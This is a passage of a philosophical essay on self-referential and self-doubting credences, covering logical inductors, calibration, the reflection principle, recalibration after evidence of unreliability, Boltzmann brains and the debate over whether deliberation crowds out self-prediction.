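A logical inductor's credences are market prices that no efficient trader can exploit. For each day n, let the liar sentence Lₙ be true exactly when its price on that day is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Lₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If it repeatedly fell to 45 cents, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. A trader could likewise profit by selling if the price repeatedly rose to 55 cents, because those sentences would be false.

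On some days the price is slightly below 50 cents and the sentence is true, while on others it is 50 cents or slightly higher and the sentence is false. If the sentences were usually true, a trader could make money by buying a share every day at about 50 cents. In this market that cannot continue, at least on days far enough apart for traders to learn each result before the next bet, so on those days the price must be below 50 cents about half the time. If the threshold were 80 cents instead, the price would be below it about 80 per cent of the time.

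This depends on the rule that traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. Suppose a trader bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one whenever it was 50 cents or more. She would buy only true sentences and sell only false ones, making about 50 cents a day for as long as the market lasted. No market could prevent this, but the rule excludes her because her orders jump at 50 cents. A permitted trader might switch gradually from buying to selling as the price rises from 49.99 to 50.01 cents, but then the market can set a price in that range at which she hardly trades.

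The market's price therefore doesn't reach a fixed point. It is wrong by about 50 cents every day, and anyone who can calculate it exactly knows whether Lₙ is true. But no trader whose bets vary continuously with the price, however steeply, can profit from these errors indefinitely.

### Calibration against an adversary

Forecasters have a similar test for credences, called *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, uses playing cards as an example. Someone who has credence 1/4 in each card of a full pack being a diamond is perfectly calibrated. If she has a credence about only one card, calibration seems to require that credence to be 0 or 1, which is absurd. Philosophers who use calibration to argue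 for the laws of probability therefore imagine adding more claims of the same kind, so that the frequency can match the credence.

Adding more claims doesn't solve the problem of the probabilistic liar. A thousand sentences like L would all be true if the agent gave each a credence of 0.4, and all false if it gave each a credence of 0.6. Caie has argued that the calibration argument for coherence, like the argument from accuracy, needs revising once such sentences are allowed, and that the revised argument no longer supports coherence.

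Statisticians had met this problem in another form. In 1985 David Oakes proved that no fixed rule for turning past outcomes into forecasts is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. In a comment on his paper, Philip Dawid gave a simple example in which it rains on a given day exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 1/2. It then rains every time the forecaster says 40 per cent and never when she says 60 per cent.

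Whether a logical inductor passes the test here depends on how we group its forecasts. If we round its prices for the daily liar sentences to the nearest cent, they are eventually all 50 cents, and about half of the sentences on suitably spaced days are true. If we separate the prices just below 50 cents from the rest, the sentences in the lower group are all true and the others are all false.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can also pass the sharper test if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. The adversary who controls the weather may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he has to choose today's weather before she draws today's forecast.

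A simplified version of a method Foster published later shows why this works. Suppose the forecaster announces either 45 or 55 per cent each day. She wants it to rain on at most half of the 45 per cent days and at least half of the 55 per cent days. So far, it has rained on six too many of the 45 per cent days and three too few of the 55 per cent days. She now announces 45 per cent with probability 1/3 and 55 per cent with probability 2/3, in inverse proportion to the errors.

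If it rains, she has a 1/3 chance of increasing the error of six to 6.5 and a 2/3 chance of reducing the error of three to 2.5. The sum of the squared errors, now 45, therefore rises by 0.25 on average. If it stays dry, the chances are 1/3 of reducing six to 5.5 and 2/3 of increasing three to 3.5, and the average rise is again 0.25. The adversary's choice makes no difference. After 10,000 days the sum will be about 2,500 on average, or less, so a typical error is at most about 50 days in 10,000. (The full method uses figures spread between 0 and 100 per cent, and closer spacing gives better calibration.)

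Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but has missed the pattern. The figure that Foster and Vohra's forecaster announces is also not a credence in the usual sense, because she draws it at random and could have announced a different one on the same evidence.

The method also fails against the brain scanner. If the lamp responds to the figure the agent has already drawn, it will be on whenever she draws 45 per cent and off whenever she draws 55 per cent.

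## Trusting one's own credences

Most forecasters are overconfident or underconfident, and sometimes they know it. Since a credence is a state of a brain or machine, people can study its reliability as they would a thermometer's. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, anyone who knows this can subtract two degrees. Sherrilyn Roush's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several theories that treat beliefs as instrument readings of this kind. But someone who corrects her own credence must use the same brain that produced it.

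### Deferring to a later credence

Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle* in 1984. If P₀ is an agent's credence now and P₁ is her credence at some later time, the principle requires that

P₀(q | P₁(q) = r) = r

For example, on the supposition that tomorrow she will have credence 0.8 in some claim, her credence in it today should be 0.8.

A weather forecaster who is about to learn something can reasonably expect her credence to stay the same on average. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.3 before she looks at her barometer. There is a 38 per cent chance that the barometer has fallen, which would raise her credence to 0.63, and a 62 per cent chance that it has not, which would lower her credence to about 0.10. The average of these two possible credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.3. If she expected the barometer to raise her credence on average, she would have a reason to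 raise it before looking.

There is also a betting argument for trusting one's future credences. Suppose someone has credence 0.8 in rain on the supposition that her credence tomorrow will be 0.6. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if it rains, with a refund if her credence tomorrow is not 0.6. If it is 0.6, he buys the ticket back for 60 cents and she loses 20 cents. He also sells her, at a price she considers fair, a second ticket that pays 10 cents if her credence tomorrow is 0.6. If it is not, she gets her 80 cents back but loses the price of the second ticket. If it is, she gains less than 10 cents on the second ticket and loses 20 cents on the first.

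Suppose a pill makes people 99 per cent sure, for an hour, that their lottery tickets will win. Dora has just swallowed one, and her ticket has a one-in-a-million chance. She knows that she will soon have credence 0.99 that it will win, so the reflection principle requires her to have that credence already, but clearly she should not. A bookmaker could still profit from her by buying the ticket for almost nothing now and selling it back to her for 99 cents when the pill takes effect. But the pill would be the cause of her loss, which would not show that anything was wrong with her earlier credence.

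Briggs points out in *Distorted Reflection* that philosophers defend Bayes' rule, as the way to change credences, with the same kind of betting argument they use for the reflection principle, one with bets at different times. If the argument proves too much about Dora, its support for Bayes' rule is also in doubt.

Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would derange him. He proposed the more general principle that an agent's present credence must lie within the range of credences she might have later. Dora violates this too, since the only later credence she expects is 0.99. However, van Fraassen claimed only that the principle must hold for agents who change their credences by conditioning on evidence, which is not how the pill works. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*,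 similarly reads the original principle as about learning, or favourable changes in general. On this reading, Dora must decide whether a change will be favourable before she can apply the principle, so she needs some other way to judge her future self.

### Forgetting and losing track of time

Reflection can also fail without any drug. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018) describes an agent who sees a coin land heads and knows that in a year she will have forgotten the result. Her credence in heads will then reasonably be 1/2, given what she remembers, but she should be certain of heads today.

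Halpern credits the philosopher John Collins with a case in which nobody forgets anything. A prisoner has two clocks that run perfectly, but one is an hour ahead of the other, and he thinks each is equally likely to be right. The guards have tossed a fair coin. They will turn off the lights at midnight if it landed heads and leave the lights on otherwise.

At half past eleven, the lights will still be on. If the slower clock is right, the clocks will then read 11.30 and 12.30. As far as he knows, it could already be half past twelve, in which case the coin must have landed tails. That leaves three equally likely possibilities (11.30 and heads, 11.30 and tails, or 12.30 and tails), so his credence in heads will be 1/3. If the faster clock is right, the clocks will read 10.30 and 11.30, and his credence in heads will still be 1/2.

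At the start of the evening, the prisoner can work out that his credence in heads at half past eleven will be either 1/3 or 1/2, with equal probability, so it will be 5/12 on average. Yet his credence now should be 1/2, even on the supposition that it will later be 1/3, because the coin toss is independent of the clocks. The original reflection principle therefore fails. Halpern thinks a weaker form of reflection holds here, since 1/2 is within the range of the prisoner's possible later credences.

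Philosophers dispute even the weaker version in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Some philosophers think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, because she knew she would wake and so has learned nothing. Others think it should be 1/3, because only a third of wakings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times. If the second group is right, she knows on Sunday that her credence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 however the coin lands.

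Halpern proves that the generalised principle holds for agents who never forget and always know the time. He adds that people and computers have limited memories, so forgetting is normal for them. An agent that is smaller than its world cannot count on meeting either condition.

### Self-respect and the overconfident witness

David Christensen has called the same-time version of reflection *self-respect*:

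P₀(q | P₀(q) = x) = x

This principle seems hard to deny for ordinary claims, though sentences such as the probabilistic liar cause problems for it. Someone who violates it considers her own present credence wrong but holds it anyway. Anyone who is coherent and knows exactly what her credence is satisfies the principle automatically, because supposing something she is already certain of does not change her credences. But Christensen and others have argued that the mere fact that I believe something is no better a reason to believe it than the fact that someone else does.

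A witness who saw a murder at close range has a credence of 0.9 that the murderer is the third man in a police line-up. She then reads a careful study of her past identifications, which found that only 70 per cent of those she made with credence 0.9 were right. A detective who knew only her credence and the study would have a credence of 0.7 that the third man is guilty. It is hard to see how the witness's memory of the face could entitle her to a higher credence, since that memory produced the 0.9 and the study measured how often such memories are right.

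Suppose an agent whose credence in a man's guilt is 0.9 tries to correct herself by updating on the fact that she has this credence. By Bayes' rule, her new credence must equal her old credence in his guilt conditional on her credence being 0.9. Self-respect requires this conditional credence to be 0.9, so nothing changes. If it were 0.7, she would be incoherent. She already knows that her credence is 0.9, so conditioning on that fact adds no information, and her credence in his guilt would have to be both 0.9 and 0.7.

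Andy Egan and Adam Elga have suggested that someone in her position should conclude that she *was* unreliable and revise her belief, without regarding herself as unreliable now. Roush objects that having been unreliable in the past gives her no reason to revise anything now.

### Roush's recalibration

Roush's own solution adds the result of the study to the supposition. Let PR be objective probability, which in this case is how often the witness tends to be right. Roush (2017), in *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, states the rule as follows:

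P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

For the witness, x is 0.9 and y is 0.7, so her new credence is 0.7. In *Second Guessing* (2009), Roush defends the rule by appealing to the Principal Principle, the widely accepted requirement that one's credence match the objective chance when one knows it. She rejects the requirement that an agent know her own credences perfectly, as well as self-respect as a rule without exceptions.

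A witness who has not yet read the study can keep both requirements and still follow Roush's rule. Suppose she starts with credence 1/3 that the identifications she makes with 0.9 confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, and credence 2/3 that they are always right. Her expected accuracy is then 0.9, as self-respect requires. When she reads the study, she updates to 0.7 by Bayes' rule. This is compatible with self-respect, which only rules out updating on the credence alone, because the study is new evidence.

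The harder case is a witness who has known for years that she is overconfident and is still 90 per cent sure. Roush describes self-doubt as having a credence of 0.9, being 99 per cent sure that one has it, and being at least 50 per cent sure that the objective probability is some other figure, such as 0.7. Roush points out that this state is coherent, because coherence alone does not settle how credences should relate to objective probabilities. But anyone who also satisfies Roush's rule cannot remain in it. The witness must be at least 49 per cent sure both that her credence is 0.9 and that the objective probability is 0.7, and in that case the man is guilty with probability 0.7. Even if he is certainly guilty in every other case, her credence in his guilt can be at most 0.49 × 0.7 + 0.51, or about 0.85. She could treat the 0.9 as a measure of how strongly her memory inclines her towards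 the third man, and let 0.7 be the first credence she forms.

She may now worry that her new credence needs correcting too. Suppose the study also found that only 60 per cent of the identifications she made with credence 0.7 were right. If she applies the study again, she will move to 0.6, and perhaps lower after that.

The witness should stop at 0.7, because the study covered her uncorrected judgements. Suppose there were 1,000 of these at 0.9, of which 700 were right, and 1,000 at 0.7, of which 600 were right. One correction moves the first group to 0.7 and the second to 0.6, which matches the results. A second correction would move the first group to 0.6, although 70 per cent of those judgements were right. She would need to correct herself again only if she had evidence that her *corrected* credences were unreliable, perhaps because she tends to misread studies. Alice had to keep adjusting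 because each new credence changed her chance of promotion, whereas the witness's beliefs don't affect who committed the murder.

In practice, nobody has enough evidence to be certain how reliable one person is about one kind of claim. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence. For example, if the witness gives equal credence to reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, she should move her credence in the claim to 0.8.

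Evidence about reliability may also count for too much. Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and Anton has judged it correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. If each becomes 60 per cent confident in his or her own conclusion, Anton gets no credit for having reasoned well. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz propose that both should be 60 per cent confident in the conclusion that the evidence supports. Roush replies that Ana cannot follow this advice, because she is mistaken about which conclusion that is.

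### Modesty about modesty

An agent can have reason to doubt its credence without knowing whether it is too high or too low. In an example from *A modesty proposal* (Carr 2019), Jane has credence 0.5 in a hypothesis when a reliable friend tells her that someone has almost certainly drugged her tea. The drug makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence, and they cannot feel it working. Jane has no more reason to raise her credence than to lower it, so she can leave it at 0.5. But she should be unsure whether 0.5 is rational, even if her tea was not drugged and she reasoned perfectly.

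Carr argues that doubt about which credences are rational is awkward for theories that derive all the rules of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy. If a rational agent knows the correct measure of accuracy and the correct way to pursue it, she can work out which starting credences were rational, so she has no room for doubt about them.

Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, defends a general principle of modesty, under which rational credences reflect evidence that the believer is fallible. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything, so the principle implies that most of them should not be confident in their controversial views. The principle is itself a controversial philosophical view, so if it is true, nobody should be very confident in it.

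Elga's solution was to exempt the principle from its own demands. Christensen objects that the thinking behind philosophers' theories of rationality is no more reliable than the thinking behind their views on Newcomb's problem. Anyone fully confident in the exempted principle would have to explain how she had found the truth where so many experts had failed.

Christensen instead imagines a student, Modini, who follows the principle even when it counts against itself. The arguments about Newcomb's problem make her 95 per cent confident that one should take both boxes. After learning that only a little over 70 per cent of decision theorists agree, she lowers her credence to 0.75. Some older students then persuade her that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence of their own fallibility. Their theory is false, but she has good reason to think they know more philosophy than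 she does. She keeps her credence at 0.75, although she now thinks it is probably irrational because she reached it by deferring to others.

*Epistemic akrasia* is holding a belief that one considers irrational, and many philosophers think that it cannot be rational. One argument comes from Horowitz. Suppose a pilot at 10,500 feet calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then remembers that lack of oxygen at that height impairs people's judgement without their noticing. If she remains confident about the fuel while thinking that her evidence probably doesn't support this, she has to conclude that she reached the truth by luck, and she might even have to consider the lack of oxygen fortunate because it led her there.

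Modini seems to have a better excuse. She expects that ignoring her own fallibility would make her beliefs less accurate, and she would rather be accurate than rational. Christensen himself once defended akrasia in this way, but he now thinks that the defence fails in general. His counterexample is Armod, who is like Modini except that the older students have also persuaded him to measure inaccuracy by the plain distance between a credence and the truth. With a credence of 0.75 that one should take both boxes, he calculates:

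- The expected error of a credence of 0.75 is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.
- The expected error of a credence of 0.95 is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275.

By his own measure, the credence he considers rational is also the more accurate one, so he cannot use Modini's excuse. Yet Christensen thinks his 0.75 is still a rational response to his evidence. Likewise, someone who measures accuracy by plain distance and knows that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time would expect certainty of heads to be more accurate than 0.6, but 0.6 is still the rational credence.

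According to Christensen, whether an agent should lower her confidence depends on why she considers her belief irrational. The pilot's reason is lack of oxygen, which is also a reason to think her sum is wrong. She would have to lower her confidence even if she had never heard of rationality. Armod's reason is only that he listened to other people, which has no more bearing on Newcomb's problem than a die's being red has on whether it will land on two.

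One might object that if Armod sees no reason to change a belief he calls irrational, he does not mean by "irrational" what other people mean. Christensen answers that people can disagree deeply about what rationality requires and still be talking about the same thing. His argument removes one objection to modesty without showing that the principle is true. The witness still has to lower her credence, whatever she thinks about rationality, because her study is evidence that she may have picked the wrong man.

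### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor, a market whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, changes its credences when it calculates for longer, as well as when it observes something new. The usual argument for reflection assumes that credences change only when evidence arrives, so it does not cover this case. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a version of reflection still holds for logical inductors.

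They begin with a weaker result, that for large n the price of a sentence on day n is close to the market's expectation, on day n, of its price on a given later day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same theory, explains why this is not enough for trust. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in a sentence and expects to become certain of it tomorrow if it is false, and certain of its negation if it is true. Her expected credence tomorrow is 1/2, the same as today's, but she expects to be completely wrong tomorrow.

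The *self-trust theorem* rules this out. Choose a threshold p and a small margin δ. Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as day 2n, and let w be a weight that depends on the price of φ on that day. The weight is 0 if the price is at most p, 1 if the price is at least p + δ, and rises steadily in between. If φ counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, and Eₙ is the market's expectation on day n, then

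Eₙ(φ · w) ≥ p · Eₙ(w)

up to an error that vanishes as n grows. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later price φ above 70 cents, the market already prices φ at 70 cents or more.

If the inequality kept failing, a trader could buy a claim worth φ · w and sell one worth p · w for more than she paid. If the price of φ on day f(n) is above p, the claim she bought is worth more that day than the one she sold. Otherwise w is 0 and both claims are worthless. She profits in both cases, but no trader can keep profiting this way against a logical inductor.

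The weight rises gradually because an exact threshold would bring back the probabilistic liar paradox. If φ is true exactly when its later price is at most 50 cents, then a later price above 50 cents implies that φ is false.

The theorem therefore gives a reasoner grounds to trust the conclusions of further thought before it knows them. Amy could have trusted in advance whatever she would conclude about the last digit of her prime. But the theorem assumes that the later prices come from the same algorithm running correctly. If somebody tampers with the machine in the meantime, the figure stored in its memory on day f(n) is not the price that the theorem is about, so a logical inductor in Dora's position would have no guarantee.

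### Boltzmann brains

In each case so far, the agent could rely on something outside the judgement she doubted. The witness could trust the study, and Dora knew what the pill did. Under some theories of the universe, an agent seems to have no such support.

In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the visible universe might have begun as a random fluctuation in a more disordered one. According to *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), Arthur Eddington pointed out that much smaller fluctuations could produce an observer, and are exponentially more likely. Such an observer, a *Boltzmann brain*, would exist only for a moment and have memories of a life that never took place.

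Page (2017) explains in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* how Boltzmann brains could outnumber ordinary observers. Ordinary observers need something like a star, and stars exist for only part of the universe's history. If random fluctuations can produce brains and the universe lasts long enough, almost every observer will be a Boltzmann brain, including almost every observer whose memories match yours.

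Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, argues that theories that imply you are probably a Boltzmann brain are *cognitively unstable*, meaning that they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", though data do not rule them out. If your knowledge of astronomy leads you to accept such a theory, you should think that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. But a Boltzmann brain has never seen the results of any observation, and its memories of astronomy are accidental. You therefore lose your reason for accepting the theory, and with it your reason for thinking that you are a Boltzmann brain.

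You cannot rule out being a newly formed brain by waiting to see whether you vanish. If you are still there a second later, you will remember having waited, but a brain that had just formed could have the same memory.

Page thinks that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject these theories, without a special principle about stability. A calculation with invented figures, comparing two theories with equal prior probabilities, shows how this might work. On the first theory, one observer in a trillion is ordinary and the rest are Boltzmann brains. All the ordinary observers have evidence like ours, as does one Boltzmann brain in a billion, by chance. On the second, there are no Boltzmann brains, and one observer in ten has evidence like ours.

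Among ordinary observers, this evidence favours the first theory by ten to one. But if you treat yourself as a random choice from all observers, your chance of having such evidence is about one in a billion on the first theory and one in ten on the second. Bayes' rule then gives the first theory a probability of about one in a hundred million, so you never come to accept it and no instability arises.

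The result depends on treating yourself as a random choice from all observers. If you consider only whether *somebody* has your evidence, the two theories remain equally probable, because both make this nearly certain in a large enough universe. On the first theory, Boltzmann brains with your evidence outnumber ordinary observers with it by a thousand to one, so your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be nearly 1/2. Carroll denies that choosing a probability distribution over observers can remove the problem. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, claims that his theory dissolves it, because what you should expect to see next depends on your present state and not on how many copies of you exist.

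A credence of nearly 1/2 that one is a Boltzmann brain does not violate the laws of probability. Carroll's charge also requires that such a brain could not rely on its physics or arithmetic, including the calculation that produced the 1/2. This is plausible, since a random brain would be right about physics only by luck. But Bayes' rule cannot represent this doubt, because the rule assumes that whoever applies it has calculated correctly.

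*Realism about the external world* (2026) raises the possibility of using this kind of argument to decide between cosmological theories. Page finds it disturbing to reject a theory for any reason other than its probability given the evidence. If Carroll's charge succeeds, nobody could be justified in believing that most observers like us are Boltzmann brains. The belief could still be true, because the number of such brains does not depend on whether anyone can have good reason to believe in them.

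## Whether an agent can have credences about its own choices

The witness at the police line-up could study her own record as a detective would and correct her credence to match it. People's choices leave a record too. Suppose Nora has taken her umbrella on nine of the last ten cloudy mornings. Today is cloudy, and a neighbour who knows her habits is 90 per cent confident she will take it. Nora knows her habits too. If she is part of the world she forecasts, what she does this morning is one of the events in it, so it seems she should also have a credence about it.

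Some philosophers hold that an agent who is still deciding what to do has no *act credences*, which are credences about which of her present options she will take. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to attribute to people credences about acts they control. Isaac Levi gave this view, the *crowding-out thesis*, its slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

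Levi lets Nora have credences about other people's choices and about her own choices next week. She can also have conditional credences, such as 0.95 that she will arrive dry if she takes the umbrella. AIXI, which has no credences about its own actions, fits this description.

The thesis does not limit what the neighbour can predict. The 2019 blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers a separate claim that does, namely that even someone with full information about a free agent cannot always predict what she will do, even though she does not choose at random.

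Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing is never certain that she will take a particular option or certain that she won't. This is fairly easy to accept, because someone who is certain what she will do seems to have nothing left to decide. Most of the dispute is about the strong thesis, that a person who is choosing has no credences at all about which option she will take.

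People who discuss the strong thesis often run together three claims:

- Act credences are impossible, so nothing in Nora's head could be one.
- Act credences are irrational, so Nora could have one but shouldn't.
- Act credences should play no part in choosing, so Nora may have one but must not use it to decide.

Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* attacks the claim that credences about one's own choices are irrational. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* describes the thesis as a ban on taking predictions about oneself into account while deliberating, which is closer to the claim about choosing. The best-known argument for the thesis starts from a definition of credence. If that definition were right, credences about one's own choices would be impossible.

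### The betting argument

The argument has three premises:

1. To have a credence of x in a claim is to be willing to buy or sell a ticket on it at the rate x, whatever the size of the ticket. With a credence of 0.6, a ticket that pays $10 is worth $6 and one that pays $5 is worth $3.
2. Someone who is deciding whether to do something can decide at the same time whether to buy a ticket on her doing it.
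3. Whether she should buy the ticket then depends on how much she would gain from it and on how much she prefers one act to the other, and not on the rate.

There is therefore no single rate at which she would trade tickets on her own act, so she has no credence about it.

Suppose that Nora would slightly rather leave the umbrella at home, and that carrying it is a nuisance she would put up with for anything over $3. Somebody offers her a ticket that costs $6 and pays $10 if she takes the umbrella. She now has four options:

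| | Takes the umbrella | Leaves it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | $4 gain − $3 nuisance = $1 | −$6 |
| Refuses the ticket | −$3 | $0 |

Her best option is to buy the ticket and take the umbrella. An observer who inferred her credence from the price would conclude that she was at least 0.6 confident of taking the umbrella, although she would have left it behind without the offer. She would refuse a ticket that cost $3 and paid $5, which has the same rate, because she would gain only $2. She would accept one that cost $96 and paid $100, because she would gain $4. The prices she accepts depend on how much she minds carrying an umbrella, which is about $3, and not on what she expected to do.

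Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Ramsey's use of bets to measure credences. Ramsey treats a person's choices as the data from which everything else is inferred. A bet on one of those choices just adds a reward to it. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that whether one will do the act one is considering is "not … an intellectual problem", since one has the power to make it true or false.

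Levi's own version goes further. Suppose Nora would rather take the umbrella anyway. She would then pay any price up to the full $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if she does, because she can make sure of winning. If the most she would pay is a measure of her credence, she is certain that she will take the umbrella. By the weak thesis, leaving it at home is no longer one of her options. The same would happen in every decision, so she would never have a worse option to reject. Levi thinks that principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an option that a person really has, so he concludes that she should not have act credences of this kind.

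Hájek objects that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain, she may not yet know which choice is rational. Amy knew that her prime had a last digit before she worked out what it was. Similarly, Nora may be sure that she will do whatever is best while she is still deciding whether a wet coat is worse than a full hand. Hájek also denies that an agent loses an option by being certain that she will not take it. For example, he could drink a shot of petrol with his dinner, even though he is certain that he will not.

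### Whether a credence must show itself in bets

Rabinowicz argues that Nora's purchase doesn't follow from her preferences, because betting that you will do something is different from deciding to do it. Nora might buy the ticket, then walk out without the umbrella and lose $6. If q is her credence that she will take the umbrella after buying the ticket, the expected value of buying is q × 1 − (1 − q) × 6 dollars, which is positive only if q is above 6/7. On this reading, she needs a credence about her own act to know whether the ticket is worth buying.

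Rabinowicz compares Nora to a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he may not be willing to accelerate if he has any doubt about whether he will change lanes. Nora's credence should be measured by the price she would pay for the ticket alone, and her willingness to buy the ticket *and* take the umbrella does not reveal that price. Levi (2007) replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that this changes the example. In his version, Nora chooses a row and a column of the table together, so she can have no doubt about whether she will take the umbrella after buying the ticket.

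A person who makes both decisions at the same moment probably can't consider the ticket separately, as Rabinowicz had already granted. The offer also changes how likely Nora is to take the umbrella, so it can't measure how likely she thought this was before the offer. He therefore accepts that she has no betting rate for her own act and rejects the premise that every credence is a betting rate.

There are good reasons, unrelated to choice, to reject the premise that credences are betting rates. Hájek is nearly certain that he will fall asleep tonight. If he bought a ticket that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his credence would drop. His present credence is still high. The Zen monk who would not bet on Mount Everest is also confident without having a betting rate. Even in ordinary cases, an offer to bet can make people suspect that the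 bookmaker knows something, and philosophers who equate credences with betting rates have to assume that this doesn't happen.

Rabinowicz also shows that act credences could be connected to betting. Suppose Nora's credence that she will take the umbrella is 0.3. Someone asks her to commit to a fixed price for trading a ticket that pays $10 if she takes the umbrella, without telling her whether she will buy or sell. She expects to break even in either role at $3, but to lose $1 as the buyer at $4 or as the seller at $2. If she has no idea which role she will have and judges by the worst case, she will accept only a price of $3, which matches her credence. Because she does not know her role, the commitment gives her no reason to take the umbrella or to leave it.

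Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so completely uncertain, so nobody could use this method to measure real act credences. The method is still a reply to anyone who thinks that a credence must correspond to *some* disposition to bet, but it doesn't prove that Nora has a credence of 0.3, or any other credence.

By 2007, Levi accepted that an agent could have act credences and did not claim they were incoherent, but he wrote that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He rejected only a credence that both describes what the agent will do and sets her betting rates. The claim that act credences are impossible therefore has little support except Ramsey's definition, which a psychologist or an engineer need not use.

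### The cost of having no credence

A gap in Nora's credences about her own act would spread to other things. Suppose her credence that she will arrive dry is 0.95 if she takes the umbrella and 0.45 if she doesn't. If she also has an overall credence of 0.8 that she will arrive dry, her act credence follows:

P(umbrella) = (0.8 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.7

The crowding-out thesis therefore implies that she can have no overall credence about arriving dry. Spohn and Levi accept that the thesis extends to every event whose probability depends on the agent's options. Hájek adds that if he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then on this thesis he can have no credence that she will worry.

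He also objects to how credences disappear and return under the thesis. Before dinner he is 50 per cent confident that he will order red wine. Under the thesis, he loses this credence when he starts to deliberate and can have one again when he has decided. Bayes' rule does not describe either change. Reflection fails too, since he cannot match his present credence to one he expects not to have. It also seems to him that he can compare his options while deliberating. If he is choosing between jobs at two universities and one raises its offer by $10,000, it is natural for him to become more confident that he will go there, although he has not yet decided.

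*Heart of DARCness* (2019), also by Liu and Price, replies that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but found new evidence at lunch and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, but she has not yet reached another figure. Similarly, an airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps turn over. If making a decision is a kind of updating, it should be no surprise that it interrupts the agent's credences.

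This answers the complaint that the gaps conflict with Bayes' rule, since any reasoner that takes time to apply the rule conflicts with it in the same way. But it makes the gap depend on how the reasoner works. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence on every day, including sentences about calculations it is far from finishing. Marple could similarly lean towards or away from the butler as she walks. Liu and Price accept that a faster or differently built reasoner could avoid such gaps, so they need another argument to show that deciding always produces one.

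Price has argued that an agent has, from her own point of view, no evidence about what she will choose, which might explain why she could not have credences about it. Hájek replies that Nora has all the evidence her neighbour has and more, since she may notice a slight inclination towards the umbrella stand that nobody else can see. It would be odd if having more evidence made her less entitled to a forecast than her neighbour.

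### Decisions as self-fulfilling beliefs

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, goes further than Rabinowicz and Hájek, arguing that an agent cannot reach a decision without beliefs about what she is deciding. In his view, these beliefs help cause the act but do not justify it.

He separates the act of taking the umbrella from the decision to take it. Nora regards taking the umbrella as under her control if she is sure that deciding to take it will lead her to take it and deciding to leave it will lead her to leave it. Her evidence about the act then comes entirely through her evidence about the decision. While she deliberates, her confidence that she is deciding to take the umbrella rises and falls with how attractive taking it looks compared with going without. If the two look equally good, she is equally confident of each. If she then notices a black cloud, she becomes more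 confident that she is deciding to take it, and she has decided once she is certain.

Nora's belief about what she will do follows what she wants to do, which looks like wishful thinking. Joyce, drawing on work by Elizabeth Anscombe and David Velleman, answers that a belief about one's own decision is *self-fulfilling*. Becoming surer that she will take the umbrella makes Nora more likely to take it, so each increase in her confidence is evidence for itself. An agent who knows that either of two beliefs would come true if she adopted it can adopt either without being wrong, which Velleman calls *epistemic freedom*. Bob had the same freedom at the edge of the chasm, and FixDT makes it the basis of all action.

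Joyce concludes that while Nora is deciding, her beliefs about what she will do need not match her record of nine mornings in ten. He limits this to acts she is deciding on now that depend only on her decision. It does not justify someone who has given up smoking six times in being certain this morning that he won't smoke in December. Ramsey made the same exception. He thought a person can treat "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a real question of fact only by regarding her future self as if it were someone else.

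Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilment is enough to explain why Nora may ignore her record. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" printed on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands on top is true because it is on top, but someone who knows that the coin is biased can still predict which it will be. Likewise, Nora's final belief will be correct whatever it is, but her record may still be good evidence of what it will be.

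### Whether an intention is a belief

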